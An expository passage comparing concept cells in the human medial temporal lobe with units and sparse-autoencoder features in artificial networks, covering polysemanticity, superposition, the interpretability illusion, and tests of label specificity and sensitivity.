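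A small example shows why such neurons are useful. Suppose a later neuron should fire to a tower during task A and to a spider during task B, but not to the opposite pairings. It adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. One input, T, is 1 for a tower and 0 for a spider. Another, K, is 1 during task A and 0 during task B. No choice of weights will work, because the totals for the two correct pairings have the same sum as the totals for the two incorrect ones, so the correct pairings cannot both be above the threshold while the incorrect ones are both at or below it.

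Suitable weights can separate the pairings if the later neuron also receives a mixed input, M, which is 1 only for a tower during task A. The total 2M − T − K is 0 for both correct pairings and −1 for both incorrect ones, so a threshold of −0.5 separates them. M has a clear meaning, "tower during task A", but many real neurons with mixed selectivity fire at different rates to many combinations and have no such simple label. A later neuron can still use them, because it needs only suitable weights.

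### Content and context in human neurons

In humans, responses appear to be much more stable. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of 16 patients. For each session, they chose four pictures that had made neurons respond in a screening earlier that day. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Last seen in real life?" The patient then saw two of the pictures and chose the one that best answered the question. Over 300 trials, each picture appeared 30 times with each question, so the researchers could vary how patients judged a picture while keeping the picture the same.

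The researchers tested whether each neuron's firing during the pictures depended on the picture, the question or a particular combination of the two. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 597 of the 3,109 neurons distinguished the pictures and 200 distinguished the questions. Chance alone would produce about three of each. Of the 597, 524 (88%) showed no overall effect of the question. One of these fired to a biscuit whatever the patient had to decide about it. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons responded to particular combinations, including one that fired to a train only when the question was "Brighter image?".

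Bausch and colleagues also measured the size of each effect, whether or not it passed the threshold. The average effect was 0.114 for the picture and 0.036 for particular combinations of picture and question, the latter barely above the 0.034 found for both in shuffled data. A program trained to identify the pictures under some questions was right 99.5% of the time under others. Context had more influence in the hippocampus than these averages suggest. Of the 174 neurons there that distinguished pictures, 37 also showed an overall effect of the question and 18 responded to particular combinations.

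The study also found cells that would look ambiguous in an ordinary screening session. One neuron fired to all four pictures after the question "Older?" but not after other questions. Someone who listed the pictures without recording the question would conclude that the neuron responded to several unrelated things, although the question explains all its responses.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, changed the context by telling stories. They recorded 737 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients. In most sessions they chose two people, at least one of whom activated a neuron, and put each in two stories with different times, places and events. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets the actor Jackie Chan, who compliments his shirt. In the other sessions, a place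 replaced the person. Patients saw each story as a sequence of pictures, then recalled it aloud, and repeated this 10 to 15 times.

While patients learned the stories, 33 units responded more to one person or place than to the other, and only one of these responded differently to the two stories about the same person. During recall, the researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 units, and none responded differently to the two stories. A separate test for similarity, rather than difference, found that responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent in at least 95% of cases. Using all the units recorded in a session, a program identified the person or place 84% of the time during learning but the story only 46% of the time; chance was 50% for both.

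Patients saw the same picture of a person in both stories, which might have made the neurons' responses look more stable than they were. But the results were similar during recall, when patients did not see the picture. Rey and colleagues used only people and places that patients already knew, so neurons might respond differently to newly learned ones.

The two studies differ less than they appear to. Bausch and colleagues found an overall effect of context in 12% of neurons that distinguished pictures, while Rey and colleagues found one in only 1 of 33 neurons (3%). If the true rate were 12%, a sample of 33 would still include at most one such neuron about 8% of the time. Bausch and colleagues also showed each combination of picture and context more times. Their questions changed what patients had to do with each picture, whereas Rey and colleagues' stories mainly changed what patients had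 to remember about a person.

### Whether the meaning changes or only its use

A neuron's role can depend on context even when its meaning stays the same. The patient uses the memory of a biscuit to judge its size after "Bigger?" and to decide how much she likes it after "Like better?". The biscuit neuron fires in both cases. Other neurons indicate which question she is answering, but an observer does not need them to know that the picture shows a biscuit rather than one of the other three. The remapping place cell is different because the location that drives it changes from one box to another. An observer cannot interpret the cell without knowing which box the animal is in, so the cell fails Thorpe's definition, while the biscuit neuron passes it for the pictures in that session.

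Adding the context to the place cell's label would give it a fixed meaning, but that meaning would be "north wall of the square box or south wall of the round box", another disjunction like "tower or spider". The train neuron has a specific meaning without a disjunction, "train while judging brightness", which an experimenter would miss by testing it with only one task. Another neuron fired only to a hamburger, but more strongly after the question "Last seen in real life?". The label "hamburger" still fits it, although the strength of its firing also carries information about the question.

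If neurons for people and things stay the same across contexts, the brain needs another way to remember who was where. Rey and colleagues suggest that cells for a person fire together with cells for a place. Their recordings do not show this directly, because the researchers could not decode the story from the recorded neurons, even though the patients remembered it. Bausch and colleagues found more direct signs of such a link in six sessions with suitable recordings, where the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. This relationship appeared during the experiment and persisted afterwards.

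Joint firing brings back the superposition problem. Someone who thinks of Chan at a waterfall and a friend in a restaurant at the same time activates the same four groups of cells as someone who thinks of the friend at the waterfall and Chan in the restaurant. Neurons that respond to particular combinations would remove this ambiguity, as would recalling the two memories at different times. Bausch and colleagues found few combination neurons, though more in the hippocampus than elsewhere.

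Stable responses also make it harder for context to resolve the ambiguity of a neuron that responds to two stimuli. A neuron that fires to both a Boeing and Leslie Nielsen would presumably still do so whether the patient was thinking about airports or films. Neither study tested this, because both selected pictures that drove different neurons. If the Boeing-and-Nielsen neuron is as stable as the biscuit neuron, context can change the odds that the patient is seeing Nielsen, but it will not stop the neuron from firing to the Boeing.

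## Artificial neurons that can be tested on millions of inputs

Researchers can rarely record a human neuron's responses to more than a few hundred pictures. In an artificial network, they can record a unit's *activation*, the number it outputs in place of a firing rate, for every image in a huge collection. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded units' responses to 721,536 photographs. If a unit didn't respond to any of that many randomly chosen images, it would almost certainly respond to fewer than about four in a million such images. Researchers can also read the strength of every connection and delete any unit.

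The ambiguous-response objection still applies to artificial neurons, even though they can be tested on millions of inputs. Large samples confirm that some units respond to unrelated things. A label can also fit a unit's strongest responses across a collection of more than a hundred thousand inputs and then fail on the next collection.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check for a hidden common feature, they started with an image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise the unit's activation. The adjusted images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shape common to all three. They call such a unit *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several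 unrelated kinds of input. Premises 1 and 2 of the objection can therefore both be true of the same unit in an artificial network. The searches for other effective stimuli have not found a face cell like this.

Olah and colleagues also traced how such units can arise. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car unit. The network instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. They call this *superposition*: a network that needs more features than it has units makes the units share them. (The superposition catastrophe is a different problem.)

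Three units can represent four features by sharing. Suppose each unit responds to a different breed of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three at 0.4. A later unit can detect the first breed by subtracting the average of the other two activations from the first, which gives 1 for that breed and 0 for a car. Another later unit can detect cars by adding all three activations. The total is 1.2 for a car and 1 for any single dog, so a threshold of 1.1 separates them. But two dogs of different breeds produce a total of 2, which the later unit would treat as a car, so sharing causes few errors as long as the things that share units seldom appear together.

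The savings are much greater in larger layers. A layer of *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. If features correspond to these directions, a single unit usually won't have one specific meaning. Plaut and McClelland would expect this, but Roy could still point to the many units in the same network that look interpretable.

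The best-studied of these neurons are curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at one orientation. Olah and colleagues support this label with seven kinds of evidence. For example, when they rotated images, one unit's activation fell as that of a unit tuned to a neighbouring orientation rose. They also worked out from the connections how the units detect curves, then set connections by hand to do the same thing, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. They do not rule out that the units also respond to a rare second kind of stimulus, partly because they could not explain many of the smaller connections. Neuroscientists have no comparable evidence about any concept cell.

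### Units that resemble concept cells

CLIP is a system that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares some of its units with human concept cells. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Of 50 units from a late layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 6%.

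An interpretable unit could still respond to several people. One responded most strongly to Donald Trump, in photographs, caricatures and political slogans, and more weakly to associates such as Mike Pence. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. The strength of its response therefore helps to distinguish Trump from Pence, whereas spike counts rarely distinguished between the stimuli that activated the human neurons Rey and colleagues studied.

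The likeness to human cells may also come simply from CLIP's training, which rewards linking pictures with words and so should produce units that respond to both. The result shows that a network can learn concept-like units, but it doesn't explain why the brain has them.

CLIP also gives a clear example of a mistaken response. According to OpenAI, a "finance" unit responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and forcing this unit to respond could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. As with the frog that snaps at a pellet, its output is then based on the wrong meaning. OpenAI also found no unit for San Francisco, although CLIP often recognises photographs taken there, so a network can evidently recognise a place without having a unit for it.

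### The interpretability illusion

Researchers commonly label an artificial neuron by finding the inputs that activate it most and looking for what those inputs share. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this practice on a language model that summarises each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from one collection of questions from the website Quora, two of Wikipedia text and one of novels.

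The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with dates and described events such as a wartime air battle. The top sentences in the novels described people taking out objects, including a business card and a walkie-talkie. A researcher who tested only the 164,246 Quora sentences would have confidently labelled it a song-meaning neuron.

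Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the collection the sentences came from, and neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

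As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked sentences by random weighted sums of all 768 numbers, and the annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of those top-ten sets. Nobody would expect the model to use a randomly chosen sum to represent something, so a clear theme among a neuron's top examples is no evidence that the neuron has a special role.

Most of this happens because the model places similar sentences close together and places the four collections in largely separate regions. On a map, the ten most northerly villages of mainland Norway are all on the Arctic coast, and the ten most northerly villages of Italy are all in the Alps, but "north" means neither coast nor mountains. Similarly, the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction through the model's space will resemble one another, but which sentences those are depends on the collection.

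The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator. One found an average of 0.56 per set and another found 1.6, which illustrates how easily people can find labels after the fact.

Some meanings did hold across all four collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, and 1.9% showed one in all four. By chance, a pair would show a trend in a single collection only 1.7% of the time, and in all four far less often. But fewer than one in ten of the trends found in one collection held in all four.

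A screening session with pictures of celebrities and landmarks is also a single collection, and a very small one. Neuroscientists label a human neuron only if it fires well above its baseline, a protection that Bolukbasi and colleagues lacked because every artificial neuron has ten top sentences, however weak its response. This threshold prevents neuroscientists from labelling a neuron that responds to nothing, but not from finding a theme that would change if the patient heard melodies instead. Neuroscientists could also borrow the random-direction control. They could rank pictures by random weighted sums of the recorded neurons' firing rates and check whether the top pictures share themes as often as a real neuron's effective stimuli do.

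### Specificity and sensitivity

A label makes two claims, and each needs its own test. *Specificity* is the fraction of a unit's activations that fit the label. A researcher has to measure it at weak as well as strong levels, because the top examples may fit when the rest do not. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit. (Gale and colleagues call the first fraction "precision" and use "specificity" for the share of non-members that stay below a threshold.)

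One unit in their study, from the 2012 image network AlexNet, had high specificity for Monarch butterflies but low sensitivity. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, so its specificity at that threshold was 98%. An earlier study by Bolei Zhou and others had counted any unit above 75% as an object detector. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and only 59 exceeded the threshold, so the unit's sensitivity was 5%. Seventy-two of the Monarch photographs did not activate it at all.

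Lowering the threshold raises the neuron's sensitivity but greatly reduces its specificity. At the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images, about 99% of the images above it were not of butterflies. The neuron clearly favours butterflies, but they made up only one in 580 of the photographs. If a threshold admits 94% of the butterflies and 12% of everything else, about 1,170 butterflies pass, along with some 86,000 other images.

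The same arithmetic applies to a concept cell. A neuron might always fire to Jennifer Aniston and to only 0.5% of other things. If one in a thousand things a person sees is Aniston, five out of six bursts will be responses to something else. In a screening session, where seven pictures out of 87 show her alone, most bursts would be responses to her.

Other measures can make a unit look even more selective. One takes the average activation for a category, subtracts the average for everything else and divides by the sum of the two. The butterfly unit scores 0.92 out of 1. Its average for other images is very low because most of them don't activate it, although about 120,000 do. Gale and colleagues examined 2,239 units in one layer, and 1,487 scored above 0.9 on this measure. Only 14 scored above 0.9 on a measure based on the top 60 images, and none was localist, meaning that it responded more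 to every member of a category than to any non-member.

Different measures can give a unit different labels, as well as different estimates of how well a label fits. When people saw computer-generated images that strongly activated another unit, they said "dogs". The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

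Bowers was one of the researchers on this study, so the result is not a critic's attempt to explain away selective units. The researchers note that AlexNet has to identify only one image at a time, unlike the recurrent networks in which Bowers had found units for letters and words. They also concede that those networks were tiny by comparison, which could explain the difference in results.

### Replacing units with learned features

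If superposition spreads features over many units, researchers can try to recover the features instead of labelling the units. The main tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a much longer list of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. If *x* is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder finds an approximation

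x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern over the layer's units, and each *a* measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training favours a close approximation in which almost every *a* is zero.

In the example with three dog units, the activations for a car are (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The autoencoder could rebuild them from three dog features, each at a strength of 0.4, but a single feature with the pattern (1, 1, 1) can replace all three. It can therefore learn four features for the three units, one for each breed and one for cars. Each feature has one meaning even though all three units are ambiguous.

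One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, has about a million features, of which about 107 are active at a time. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.01% of the words or word fragments the model reads. By comparison, Waydo and colleagues estimated that human medial temporal neurons respond to 0.54% of pictures.

The autoencoder's approximation also leaves out part of *x*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a common remedy, in which researchers calculate the missing part and add it back so that the model's output stays the same. This remainder is not part of any learned feature, so labelling every feature would still not fully describe what the layer encodes.

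### Whether features respond when they should

Researchers usually label features, like neurons, by reading the texts that activate them. This can reveal poor specificity but not poor sensitivity, because they don't see the texts that should have activated the feature but didn't. To find such texts, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, took 15 passages that activated each feature, gave them to another language model, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

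They deliberately gave the language model no label. If a feature called "harmful requests" does not respond to some harmful requests, the feature may be faulty or the label may be too broad. But if the feature does not respond to a new passage that readers cannot tell from the old ones, the breadth of the label cannot explain the failure, because no sensible narrowing of the label would exclude that passage.

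Of 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature autoencoder for Gemma, 2,061 met the conditions for testing. An automated test rated 1,347 of these as highly interpretable, but 82 of those responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Each feature was tested on only ten passages, so some of these low scores could be due to chance. But if every feature truly responded to 87% of suitable passages, which is about the average for autoencoders of this size, only about seven of the 1,347 should respond to half or fewer. At least some features therefore have a clear theme but miss many of the inputs that fit it.

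When new passages failed to activate a highly interpretable feature, the passages do not seem to have been at fault. Human judges saw 62 such passages, mixed with real examples and with passages written for other features. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the feature.

Most features did well, though, and the 82 were only 6% of the 1,347 tested. The true proportion may be higher, because Tian and colleagues could test only fairly common features that still responded to shortened passages. These requirements excluded 79% of features in the largest autoencoders, and the researchers suspect that the selection favoured simple ones.

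Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity: between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven designs of smaller autoencoder, including one designed to scale better.

### Features that split or disappear into others

A single feature of a small autoencoder can also correspond to two or more features in a larger one, which is called *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this with features for the first letter of a word. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the letter from one feature, then from two. For words beginning with L, the second feature made the classifier much better, which suggests that the autoencoder had split "begins with L" in two. For N, one feature worked nearly as well as two.

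Plaut and McClelland asked how finely a localist theory should divide the class of toast. The same question arises with autoencoders, and the answer depends partly on how many features the researcher provides. A claim that a model has one feature for a letter rather than two is therefore partly a claim about the autoencoder.

*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Tian and colleagues explain it with features for mathematics and algebra. Every passage about algebra is also about mathematics, so both features should be active. But training rewards the autoencoder for keeping few features active, and it can activate one fewer by building the mathematics pattern into the algebra feature. The mathematics feature is then inactive for algebra but still responds to geometry and calculus. Its top examples are all mathematical, so it passes a test of specificity, and those examples don't show that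 it misses algebra. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in autoencoders that were wider or had fewer features active at once.

Absorption is one known cause of poor sensitivity, although Tian and colleagues did not establish how many of their failures it explains. Absorption results from how researchers train autoencoders, so it is not evidence that neurons in a brain have such gaps. Unlike a neuron, an autoencoder feature is only the researcher's approximation of something in the model.

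### Several labels for one unit

Another response to ambiguity is to keep the units but give each one more than one label. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduces a method that collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and asks a language model to describe each group. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but the method produced descriptions of it that included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words such as "a" and "an".

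PRISM then measures how similar the five descriptions are. The less similar they are, the more polysemantic the unit. This is close to a measure of Plaut and McClelland's perplexity.

To test a label, the researchers generated text that fitted it and compared the unit's activations on that text with its activations on ordinary text. The table gives the average probability that a passage fitting the label activates the unit more than an ordinary passage does, where chance is 0.5.

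| Units tested | Best of five PRISM labels | Average of five PRISM labels | Earlier method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five labels for a neuron scored 0.85, much higher than the earlier method's single label. Because PRISM had five attempts, the fair comparison is with the best of five labels taken from other neurons, which scored 0.65. PRISM's score is still clearly better. The average PRISM label was no better than the earlier method's single label.

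The researchers also conclude that they could describe neurons more reliably than autoencoder features. The table supports this only weakly, because the neurons and the features come from different models. The scoring may also penalise features that are usually silent, because the researchers' formula counts a tie as a failure, and a feature that stays at zero for both passages produces a tie. Frequent ties would explain why the Gemma features averaged 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

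The Gemma features had the most similar sets of labels of all the units tested, as one would hope if autoencoders separate meanings. But those labels predicted the features' activations poorly, so five descriptions of a unit can agree with one another and still be wrong.

PRISM improves on a list of the ten strongest examples, but it is still vulnerable to the interpretability illusion because its passages all come from one collection of web pages and all produce very high activations. The check against human judgement was also small, since one of the researchers labelled the groups for just six units.

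### The case for going back to neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. It concerns *circuits*, sets of connected units that account for a model's behaviour on a particular task. Recent studies have built circuits from learned features without comparing them with circuits built from ordinary neurons, so nobody knows how much the features add. The paper recommends that new methods include this comparison, and that researchers try everything they can with neurons first. It suggests that a change in the design of language models may have helped, by letting them store more features while keeping each neuron seldom active.

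According to the paper, even a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and researchers need better ways to group and describe them. Using autoencoder features does not make circuits small either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, altering a single input changed about 10,700 to 31,100 features, any of which could belong to the circuit. By comparison, the whole model has 239,616 neurons.

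A sparse circuit needs few neurons for one task, but each of those neurons may also be used in other tasks. The InceptionV1 unit for cat faces and car fronts could belong to a small circuit for recognising cats and to another for recognising cars. A researcher who studied only the cat circuit would have good reason to call the neuron a cat unit. The case for neurons is therefore compatible with polysemantic units, because the choice of task supplies the context needed to interpret them. This falls short of Roy's claim that an observer can interpret a unit by itself.

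### What carries over to the brain

Olah and colleagues think superposition occurs because networks have too few units to give each feature its own. The human medial temporal lobe may not have this shortage. It has roughly a billion neurons, so even a person who knew a million things could have a thousand neurons for each. If neurons there are polysemantic, the reason may be different. For example, they may have to link things that a person encountered together, which would produce related responses more often than arbitrary ones. The argument from the number of neurons is weaker for regions that have to represent countless visual features as well as familiar things.

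The proportions of interpretable units in CLIP or of insensitive features in Gemma also cannot be used to infer how many such cells a brain contains, because they depend on the network's design, its training and, for learned features, the autoencoder. Neuroscientists can use the same tests of sensitivity and specificity, but testing specificity requires far more stimuli. If a neuron responds to only 80% of the pictures that fit its label, the probability that it responds to all of 20 new ones is about 1%, so a single session is enough to reveal modest failures of sensitivity. Testing specificity requires a search through everything that does not fit the label. A computer can do much of that search for an artificial unit, but a patient with electrodes in place for a week or two cannot look at 700,000 photographs.
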